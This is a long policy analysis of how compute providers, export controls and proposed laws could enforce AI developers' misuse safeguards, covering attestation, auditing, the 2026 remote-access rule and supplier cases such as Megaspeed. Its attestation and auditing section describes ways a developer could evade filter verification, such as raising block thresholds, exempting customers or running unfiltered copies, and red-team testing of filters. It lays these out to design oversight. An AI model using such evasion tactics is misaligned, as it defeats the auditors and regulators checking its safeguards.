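A provider can use its own software layer to measure activity in an ordinary virtual machine, but it doesn't normally look inside, and law and contracts restrict how far it may do so. Confidential computing lets a developer prove which filter it is using, but it can also hide the machine's contents from the provider completely, so the provider can't check the filter for itself.

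A customer who rents a bare machine installs the operating system, so they could falsify the readings that Rahman and Tajdari use. The provider still controls the building, the power supply and the network. It could attach probes like those of Gargiulo and Kulp to a random sample of chips, which would be much easier for the provider than for a regulator with no access to the site. The provider could also still check the bill and the network traffic.

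A developer that controls the whole site can withhold all of this from outsiders. Koopmanschap and Barten compiled a list of measures from eight proposals for international agreements. Seven of the proposals include on-site inspectors, four include measuring devices outside the chips, and three include rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. Most of these measures would verify how a developer uses its chips and would require permanent access or frequent visits.

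*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) looks for evidence that would remain reliable even if the owner had tampered with both the server and the chip. The method measures timing and memory signals that change when a GPU is busy. These measurements could help expose a chip that is being used secretly, but they do not show whether the model on it has any safeguards.

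### Attested software, test queries and certificates

Remote attestation could give a provider evidence that a filter is running without letting it read users' conversations. An auditor would first approve a package containing the model, the filter and the software that passes requests between them. Each server would then sign a statement that it was running this package.

The package has to include the filter's settings. Many filters score each answer and block those that score above a threshold, so a developer could keep the approved filter but set the threshold too high to block anything. A list of exempt customers would likewise turn the filter off for everyone on it. If these settings are in a separate file that the signed statement does not cover, the statement will stay valid even if the developer changes them.

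A developer could also run the approved package on some servers and an unfiltered copy of the model on others. The provider's usage records show how many machines the customer rents, and workload classification can suggest which of them are doing inference. The provider could then request a signed statement from each of those machines and investigate any that failed to produce one. But it cannot see servers at another company, so a regulator would have to collect the statements from all the providers.

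Auditors would still have to test whether the filter works. Suppose they send 300 harmful requests and the service blocks all of them. If the filter let through one such request in 100, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The auditors can therefore be fairly confident that it lets through fewer than 1 percent. To show with the same confidence that it lets through fewer than one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 requests, which is still little work if software sends them and sorts the answers.

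The calculation holds only for requests like those in the test. A determined user will try many unusual wordings until one works, so the auditors also need skilled testers who do the same. They may also need permission to run these tests. Google Cloud's acceptable use policy forbids testing its services "to find limitations or vulnerabilities" unless the customer's agreement allows it, and Microsoft permits tests of its generative AI services only under its own rules. If auditors have to apply for permission account by account, the developer or provider will know which accounts are theirs. A regulator could avoid this by requiring developers and providers to give general permission in advance and by letting auditors open accounts under other names.

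Auditors using secret accounts would still miss a developer like Halden, the invented company that switched off its filters for some customers. If 2 percent of accounts had no filters and auditors could test accounts at random, testing 149 would give them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one without filters. But auditors can normally open only new accounts, while a company is more likely to make exceptions for large customers it has known for years. Auditors would need a list of exceptions from the developer, or customers willing to let them test from inside their accounts.

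An approved auditor could put these findings into a certificate that names the model version, describes the filters and monitoring, records the test results and sets an expiry date. The provider would only have to confirm that the certificate was genuine and still valid, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of bioweapons or cyberattacks. The developer would bear most of the cost. In the simplest arrangement, the developer would also choose and pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors itself and repeating some of their tests.

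Certificates also go out of date, sometimes within days, because developers often change their models and filters. Attestation would reveal that the software on the servers no longer matched the certified version, but not whether the change was an improvement. A developer that discovered a new way around its filter might have to choose between leaving the filter vulnerable until an auditor could approve the repair and running software that its certificate did not cover. The rules could allow urgent repairs and have an auditor examine them afterwards, but until then the provider would again have to rely on the developer's word.

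## What the law already demands of those who supply compute

Neither American nor EU law requires compute providers to ask developers for a safety certificate, though a provider could check one in seconds. American law does require suppliers to refuse some customers. It has restricted sales of AI chips since 2022 and large-scale rental of them abroad since November 2026. Whether a customer is refused depends almost entirely on where it is based and who owns it. Other laws deal with misuse safeguards, but they bind developers, not their suppliers.

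### Controls on chips since 2022

On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licences to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that computed just as fast but exchanged data with other chips more slowly, which kept them outside the rule. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later by dropping the test of data exchange speed and relying mainly on total processing performance (TPP).

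TPP multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. In 16-bit arithmetic it is half as fast but the numbers are twice as long, so the TPP is the same. The 2023 rule covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some with a lower TPP but high performance for their area.

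Since November 2023 the bureau has also required a licence to export these chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under an American arms embargo, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere. The bureau issued guidance in May 2026 to make clear that the requirement was still in force, according to *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

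In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, where it had previously presumed that it would refuse them. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and meet a separate limit on memory speed.

Several of the conditions listed in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, protect American buyers. For example, the total processing performance of the exported chips may be no more than half of that shipped to customers in the United States. The applicant must also describe the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures for preventing unauthorised remote use. The supply of these chips therefore already depends on how the buyer controls access to its machines. However,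 this condition only concerns who logs in, so a buyer can meet it while running a model with no filters.

### Two Biden-era rules

The Biden administration tried to go further, starting with cloud companies. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule similar to the know-your-customer scheme that Egan and Heim had published a few months earlier. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to tell the department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

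Unlike the chip controls, this second duty depended on what a model might be able to do. But the provider would only have had to file a report, and the same one whether the developer was careful or careless. The scheme did not cover American customers. The department had not made the rule final when President Biden left office, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind its provisions on AI training.

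The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came closer to setting conditions on how customers protect their models. It divided the world into close allies, countries under an arms embargo, and a large group containing everyone else. Companies in that last group could buy only limited numbers of chips unless they won approval for their data centres, which required them to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures would get access to the most advanced models and to large clusters of chips.

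The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also introduced the first export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to most countries. Published weights were exempt, so a developer could have avoided the control by publishing its model's weights, which is the worst outcome for misuse safeguards. The control made more sense as a way to stop China from obtaining secret American models than as a way to prevent misuse.

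Even so, the rule made access to chips depend on one real safeguard, the security of the weights. Its conditions for buying chips did not include refusals, filters or account monitoring. In May 2025, just before most of the rule would have applied, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 for its office in Singapore could legally rent one there. The law firm Wiley explains why in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a 2009 opinion that export rules did not cover providing computing capacity through a cloud, because the customer received no hardware, software or controlled technology. It confirmed this view in 2014, long before anyone trained a frontier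 model on rented machines.

The bureau issued an interim rule on remote access on November 16, 2026, and it took effect three days later. As Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports, the bureau attributed the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out its terms. (The text uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what everyone else calls AI, as a recent executive order requires.)

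Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to a company based in an embargoed country or in Macau. Anyone who later moves the chips to such a data centre, or starts using them for such customers where they are, also needs a licence. This is less direct than treating remote access itself as an export, which is how some news summaries describe the rule. In American export law, being aware of a high probability counts as knowing, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking.

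The rule therefore controls rental through the supply of chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest legal commentary, notes that the rule applies even to people who had no part in the original sale. The rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made equipment, however small their share of the equipment's value.

### How much compute is "significant"?

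The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. Dividing by the H100's figure gives

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

This is very little compute by the standards of frontier training. To convert TPP back into speed in 16-bit arithmetic, multiply it by 10^12 and divide by 16. The threshold comes to 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or 3 × 10^17 if the developer achieves 40 percent of the top speed. At that rate a run of 10^26 operations takes

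10^26 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

which is about ten and a half years. In 8-bit arithmetic it would take a little over five. A developer that wanted to finish the run in 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic would need about 43 times the threshold, or more than 32,000 H100s.

However, a cluster at the threshold could complete a run of 10^24 operations in about 39 days. Based on the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier, a developer might match a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations using that much compute within two to four years. A low threshold will therefore stay useful for longer than one set at the frontier. It also covers customers who only run a model for their users, which takes far fewer chips than training one. But the rule also affects many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI.

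An operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among its own linked buildings. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of two linked sites, neither site is over the limit, but their combined TPP is 12.7 million, so the provider needs a licence. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

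A customer could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated providers. It would need about 11 providers to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a year, and the chips would have to exchange data between companies, which slows training. Splitting the chips this way would matter much less for serving a model.

### Who counts as a Chinese customer

Whether the rule applies to a customer depends on where the customer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. A deal in Norway shows why the parent matters. Morales (2026) describes in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* how the British compute provider Nscale rented chips in a Norwegian data centre to Spring, a Singaporean subsidiary of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Spring accounted for 73 percent of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale did not mention ByteDance directly in its filings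 for an American stock market listing.

If the provider had checked only the customer's own address, it would have found Singapore and missed the Chinese ownership. The new rule requires the provider to trace that ownership to China, and the bureau expects data centres, exporters and foreign foundries to do such thorough checks. The deal would also be large enough to qualify. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 2,000 of them total about 72 million, six times the threshold.

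Even then, ByteDance's provider might not need a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses videos for a social media user, because the bureau doesn't consider them the same threat to national security. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know what the customer is doing with the chips as well as who the customer is. Since recommender systems and language models can run on the same chips, the provider may need the kind of workload monitoring that Rahman and Tajdari tested, or may take the customer's word.

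### Five countries and a deadline

The rule also requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries to China unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. So a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that Amazon could install in the same city without one.

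The commerce secretary can add more countries. The bureau says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and further licence requirements. The rule is also stricter on foundries, which must presume that certain advanced chips they make for other companies are restricted AI chips. They now have fewer ways to rebut that presumption if the designer comes from a country subject to a licence requirement.

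Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. An operator that carries on without one will "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for any provider that needs new chips every few years to stay competitive. However, Morrison Foerster thinks some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past arrangements are open to challenge. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027, so the bureau may still change it.

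Early signs suggest that suppliers are responding. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that companies delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI cloud business after the rule appeared, according to a summary by AIAIAI.FYI (*SemiAnalysis*, 2026). Nvidia also reportedly told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. The estimates come from one firm and date from the first weeks, and some of the delayed business may resume once the bureau grants licences.

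The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described limits on remote access as a move from blocking individual shipments to managing the use of compute over time. A condition about safeguards would need the same continuing control. Under the rule, a provider's access to future chips already depends on which customers it serves, and the provider must keep checking them. In principle, the bureau could similarly refuse chips to data centres that serve developers without certified safeguards.

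### What the rule leaves out

The bureau justifies the rule partly by the danger of misuse, saying that a model trained on this compute could support weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation, among other things. But the licence requirement does not depend on whether a model would refuse to help with any of them. A provider needs a licence to supply this compute to a Chinese developer with strict filters and well-guarded weights. It would not need one to rent 100,000 H100s in Norway to Halden, the invented developer that switched off its filters, if Halden had its headquarters in France.

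The bureau will review licence applications case by case, so it could consider safeguards when a Chinese developer's provider applies. It has not announced that it will, and doing so would not cover the five developers that Epoch AI tracks, all of which are American.

The rule also seems to leave out machines in the United States. It applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and the bureau describes its target as overseas data centres. If Shenzhen University rented restricted chips in Virginia through Amazon's cloud, only data would cross a border. The 2024 proposal on cloud customers would have required American providers to check the customer's identity in that case.

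American export law on model weights has become weaker. The November rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including 4E091, the export classification for model weights. This changed little in practice, because the government had never enforced the control. But it removed the only part of export law that dealt directly with a misuse safeguard, on the same day that the government tightened its controls on compute.

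### Bills that came closer

California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have put duties on both the companies that rent out computing power and the developers that rent it. The developer rules would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before training, a developer would have had to protect the model against theft, prepare a way to shut it down completely and write a safety plan. Before release, it would have had to take reasonable care to add safeguards against catastrophic harm, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

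Operators of computing clusters with a top speed of at least 10^20 operations a second would also have had to vet some customers. That speed takes about 50,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and is 67 times the federal threshold of November 2026. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and keep these records for seven years.

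The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything it was running for that customer. This is the enforcement role that Heim and colleagues describe. Yet SB 1047 did not require the operator to use this power when a developer lacked safeguards, or to ask for proof of safeguards before renting out its machines. The state's attorney general would have taken developers who broke the rules to court. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a law that covered only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. Hooker's objection to compute thresholds is similar.

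Three months later, five US senators introduced a federal bill with more detail on misuse. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), or S.5616, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The office would have dealt only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

A developer planning to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have had to test it with an evaluation designed by the office. The office would have used a standard rubric to judge from the results whether the model had sufficient safeguards against dangerous outputs. It would have measured danger against what a person could do without access to a frontier model. The office could have taken up to 90 days to review the model and could have banned its release. The developer could then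 have asked for a second review or appealed to the commerce secretary. Developers would also have had to meet standards for adversarial testing and for protecting their weights.

This amounts to a set of minimum safeguards with an official to enforce them. Knowingly releasing a banned model carried a sentence of up to ten years in prison, and breaking other parts of the law carried fines of up to $1 million a day. Publishing the weights counted as a release, so a developer could not have avoided the review by making its model open.

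The bill's duties for suppliers were much narrower. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have had to check only foreign customers, recording their names, owners, internet addresses and where they would use the product. They would also have had to report transactions that could threaten national security. Owners of data centres above 10^20 operations a second would have had to report each site's location and owner. The daily fines would also have applied to suppliers.

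But the bill did not connect its two halves. It would not have required a cloud company to check whether the office had approved a model before renting out machines to serve it. The company would not have broken the ban on release by doing so, because the bill defined release as an action by the developer. One more sentence could have connected the two halves by forbidding providers to supply large-scale capacity for a model that the office had banned. The senators introduced the bill only two weeks before the end of that Congress, and it lapsed.

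The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the Commerce Department could regulate remote access to controlled technology directly, rather than through controls on the movement of chips. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026. Its definition of remote access gives examples of dangerous uses, including training a model that could evade human control through deception, find and exploit software flaws automatically, or make it much easier to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

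These are close to the harms that minimum safeguards are supposed to prevent, and no other American proposal on compute names them so clearly as reasons to deny access. But the bill would apply only to foreign users. It also refers to what a model could do, and most misuse safeguards don't change a model's abilities, so a model that could design a pathogen but reliably refuses would presumably still count as dangerous. The department could write rules that credit good safeguards, but the bill would not require it to.

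### Location checks and the defence bill

The Chip Security Act, the bill on location verification for exported chips, is still before Congress. It would help the bureau enforce its other rules, including the one on remote access, because a licence does little to control chips if nobody knows where they went.

Supporters of chip controls often try to attach them to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In October 2025 the Senate added the GAIN AI Act to its version, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other embargoed countries. Negotiators removed it before President Trump signed the final law in December 2025. The GAIN AI Act, too, would have sorted customers by nationality, so a careless American developer would have had the same priority as any other American buyer.

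### The bills of late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer bills that focus on developers. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, is the strictest proposal. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Hashim writes that this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The White House has also given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

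The FRONTIER Act is the mildest and sets no binding federal safety standards. When its sponsors first introduced it, Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* described its provisions for independent audits and transparency reports for large frontier developers. It grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue.

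None of the duties Hashim and colleagues describe falls on compute providers or chip sellers. The closest is a provision in the SAFE AI Act that would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, make companies comply with limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, so CAISI might be able to cap how much a developer used. The developer would have to observe the cap, though a regulator could check compliance most easily by asking the provider for its billing records.

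These bills could still provide a public authority that decides whether a model is safe enough, which the rental schemes lack. A cloud company could easily check for a MONITOR Act licence before renting out machines to serve a model, but Congress would have to add a duty to do so. Another difficulty is that, while the SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, most of the Act's other measures would start only after 18 months.

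### State and European law

The states that have passed frontier AI laws also chose to regulate developers. The Carnegie Endowment found that after the dispute over SB 1047, state legislators put more weight on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report serious incidents and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure unreleased weights. SB 53 contains none of SB 1047's duties for operators of computing clusters. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Having to publish their own plans puts some pressure on developers to write good ones, but this is weaker than a minimum standard that applies to all of them.

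The EU's AI Act demands more of the developer. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", but the term doesn't refer to compute providers.) It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, including with adversarial methods, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply, and it can order them to restrict or withdraw a model. The Act doesn't require compute providers to refuse service to these developers. But the duty to protect infrastructure affects compute providers indirectly, because a developer that rents their machines has to obtain that protection through its contract.

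The table separates conditions on the customer's identity from conditions on how a developer protects its model.

| Rule or bill | Status | Who the customer is | How the developer protects its model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | In force since 2022 | Decisive: destination and headquarters | Not considered |
| H200 sales to China | Allowed case by case since January 2026 | Decisive, and the buyer must screen remote users | Not considered |
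| Rule on cloud customers | Proposed in January 2024 | Foreign customers only | Not considered |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Repealed in November 2026 | Decisive: country group | Security of data centres and weights |
| Remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Decisive: headquarters of the ultimate parent | Not considered |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bill | Foreign users only | Considers a model's dangers, not its safeguards |
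| Chip Security Act | Bill | Helps to trace buyers | Not considered |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Cluster operators check identity and purpose | Required of developers |
| S.5616 | Lapsed | Suppliers check foreign customers | Required of developers |
| SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts | Draft and bill | No duty described for suppliers | Required of developers |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | No duty described for suppliers | Audits, but no binding standards |
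| EU AI Act | In force | No duty to refuse customers | Required of developers |

### What existing powers could do

The American government could probably impose some safeguard conditions without a new law, but mainly abroad. The bureau already attaches conditions to export licences, and for the H200 it accepted a buyer's own screening procedures as one of them. It could ask a foreign data centre to show that its large customers secure their weights, as the AI Diffusion Rule would have required of the data centre itself. It might also ask for certified filters that block help with biological weapons, since preventing the spread of such weapons is a recognised purpose of export control. A condition about fraud or harassment would be harder to justify on those grounds.

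However, AI chip exports to most countries outside the embargoed group now need no licence, so the bureau would first have to bring back a wider licence requirement like the one it just repealed. Foreign governments and American chipmakers strongly opposed that rule in 2025.

None of this would apply to an American developer that rents compute in the United States from an American company, because there is no export to license. The federal government would need a statute to regulate such rentals, as Heim and colleagues acknowledged in 2024, and the statute would have to survive any constitutional challenge. Until Congress passes one, an American provider that wants to require safeguards from domestic customers has to do so in its own contracts.

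## Whether suppliers would refuse a customer

Standard cloud terms probably already let an American provider suspend a developer that ignores serious misuse. But a provider might be reluctant to do so, because frontier developers are among the largest customers compute providers have ever had, and several providers own stakes in them.

### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

The table lists the main ties, based on company announcements and press reports up to May 2026. Many of the investment figures are maximums that depend on later conditions.

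| Developer | Suppliers that own or have invested in it | Examples of what it has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27 percent in October 2025), Amazon (up to $50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) | $250 billion from Microsoft, about $300 billion from Oracle, $138 billion from Amazon |
| Anthropic | Amazon (up to $33 billion), Google (up to $40 billion in a 2026 deal), Nvidia (up to $10 billion), Microsoft (up to $5 billion) | More than $100 billion from Amazon over ten years, $30 billion from Microsoft, $1.25 billion a month from SpaceX |
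| Google DeepMind | Google | Mostly supplies itself |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta | Mostly supplies itself; $14.2 billion from CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | SpaceX; Nvidia invested before the merger | Mostly supplies itself |

OpenAI's contract with Oracle reportedly runs for about five years, which makes it worth some $60 billion a year. Oracle's entire revenue in the financial year to May 2025 was $57 billion. Oracle is also borrowing heavily to build the data centres, and it would still have to repay that debt if it refused to serve OpenAI.

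Anthropic pays SpaceX about $41 million a day under its lease. The highest fine in S.5616, the Senate bill introduced in December 2024, was $1 million a day. If a law ordered SpaceX to stop serving Anthropic and fined it that amount for disobeying, SpaceX could pay the fine every day and keep about 98 percent of the rent.

These figures overstate the loss somewhat, because a supplier can rent the chips to someone else. As long as AI chips are scarce, a supplier could probably find new tenants for a site full of Nvidia GPUs within months. Project Rainier would be harder to fill, since Amazon equipped it with its own Trainium chips and few other customers have software ready for them.

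A supplier that has invested in a developer would lose both sales and part of the value of its investment if it suspended service for long. Microsoft's share of OpenAI, for example, was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. These potential losses make a public refusal less likely. But an investor also suffers if the developer's model helps someone carry out an attack, so it still has reason to want good safeguards, and it can press for them in private long before it considers a suspension.

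One supplier's refusal might not achieve much. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from several companies, and if one withdrew, the others would welcome the business. The provider that refused would lose the revenue, while the developer might only have to delay its next model.

### When suppliers have cut off customers

Cloud companies have occasionally dropped customers for causing harm. The best-known case is Parler, a social network popular with supporters of President Trump. Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended Parler's account on January 10, 2021, four days after the attack on the US Capitol. AWS said that over several weeks it had alerted Parler to 98 posts that encouraged violence, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material.

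Parler sued the next day. On January 21 a federal judge declined to order AWS to restore the service, and Parler stayed offline until February 15, when it returned with a smaller hosting company. AWS was able to act within days under its ordinary terms, citing missing safeguards. But Parler was a very small customer for Amazon, which was under intense public pressure to act.

Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit involved a more valuable customer. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud for a mass surveillance programme. An earlier review that Microsoft commissioned had found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken the company's terms of service. This time Microsoft examined its own business records, without opening the customer's files, and found support for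 parts of the report. On September 25 the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli defence ministry, so it gave up only a small part of the business. According to the Guardian, the unit had already moved its data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft acted only after journalists had done much of the investigation, which suggests that a provider's own records are more useful for confirming suspected misuse than for detecting it.

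Refusals of service to AI companies have mostly had commercial motives. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. One of Anthropic's founders said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic withheld a model rather than chips, but the case shows how quickly a supplier can act when a customer might help a competitor.

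There appears to be no public case of a compute supplier cutting off a frontier developer because its misuse safeguards were inadequate. Suppliers had a reason to do so in January 2026, when users of xAI's Grok model were producing many sexualised images of real people, including children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. xAI owned most of its machines, so no cloud provider could have shut it down, but it needed a steady supply of new chips from Nvidia. On January 6, during the scandal, xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in which Nvidia was an investor.

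### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Chip sellers already have a legal duty to refuse some customers. In 2026 Congress began to examine how Nvidia had carried out that duty with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing capacity in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware, Megaspeed grew out of a Chinese gaming business and committed to buying billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware within a short time. American officials noticed that it was importing more chips than its known data centres could hold.

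The Justice and Commerce Departments gave this chronology in a joint statement (Department of Justice, 2026). Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 for possible export violations and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company. The Justice Department then took over what had become a criminal investigation.

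On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department filed a rule adding Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Sellers now need a licence, which the government will normally refuse, to supply them with anything covered by American export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule refers to a "significant risk" of diversion but does not state that any took place. Nobody had been publicly charged by December 1, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

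The more damaging claims come from Bloomberg, whose reporting Stanciuc (2026) summarises in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales. Bloomberg also found that when Nvidia told American officials how many chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners, its count was 50,000 too low. Nvidia said it had visited eight data centre operators to check on the chips, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment.

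These reports don't show that Nvidia knowingly broke its own ban. Its chips usually reach customers inside servers that other companies build and sell, so a shipment in November could have come from one of those companies. A chip designer's refusal therefore does little unless these partners refuse too, and they may have reasons to ignore violations. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 federal prosecutors accused a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of running a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China. He has pleaded not guilty, and the prosecutors did not accuse the company.

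Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement quoted in China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), it said American officials, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites and found no violations. Nvidia also used to defend Megaspeed, saying investigators had "debunked" the claims of diversion.

Nvidia's position has since changed. On December 1, 2026, Jensen Huang told two House committees in a written statement that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. Two days later he told the Senate only that he had not believed it was doing so. *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* (Hanson, 2026) compares the two statements and quotes Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman, as saying that Huang admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached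 China. Huang also said at the Senate hearing that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (IANS, 2026).

If that is right, Nvidia's inspections did contribute to the decision, but they came late. Commerce had been investigating since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed only after officials had asked for its records. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, also had an undisclosed relationship with a Megaspeed executive, which gave him a personal as well as a commercial reason to think well of this customer. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which China denies, and Huang says he never gave her confidential information.

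The government was not much quicker. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that several departments had for months wanted to blacklist Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). Unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025 and said a senior Commerce official had given permission. The department says it acted "strictly by the book". Huang resigned in mid-November 2026, and Nvidia reinstated him after President Trump intervened.

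Nvidia has created two executive posts for compliance and a board committee on export controls, and it plans to use its chip-tracking software more widely. But Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia had to establish who owned Megaspeed and whether the chips were where they should be. Those checks were simpler than the ones a safety condition would need, partly because chips can be counted. A seller that struggled with them would be a poor judge of output filters and account monitoring.

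### When the government wants fewer limits

A government can also use its power over suppliers to weaken a developer's restrictions. In July 2025 the US defence department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted permission for every lawful use. It said it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

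Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of February 27, 2026. The department threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry, or to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a measure meant for companies that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. Anthropic did not give way. On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have commercial dealings with Anthropic.

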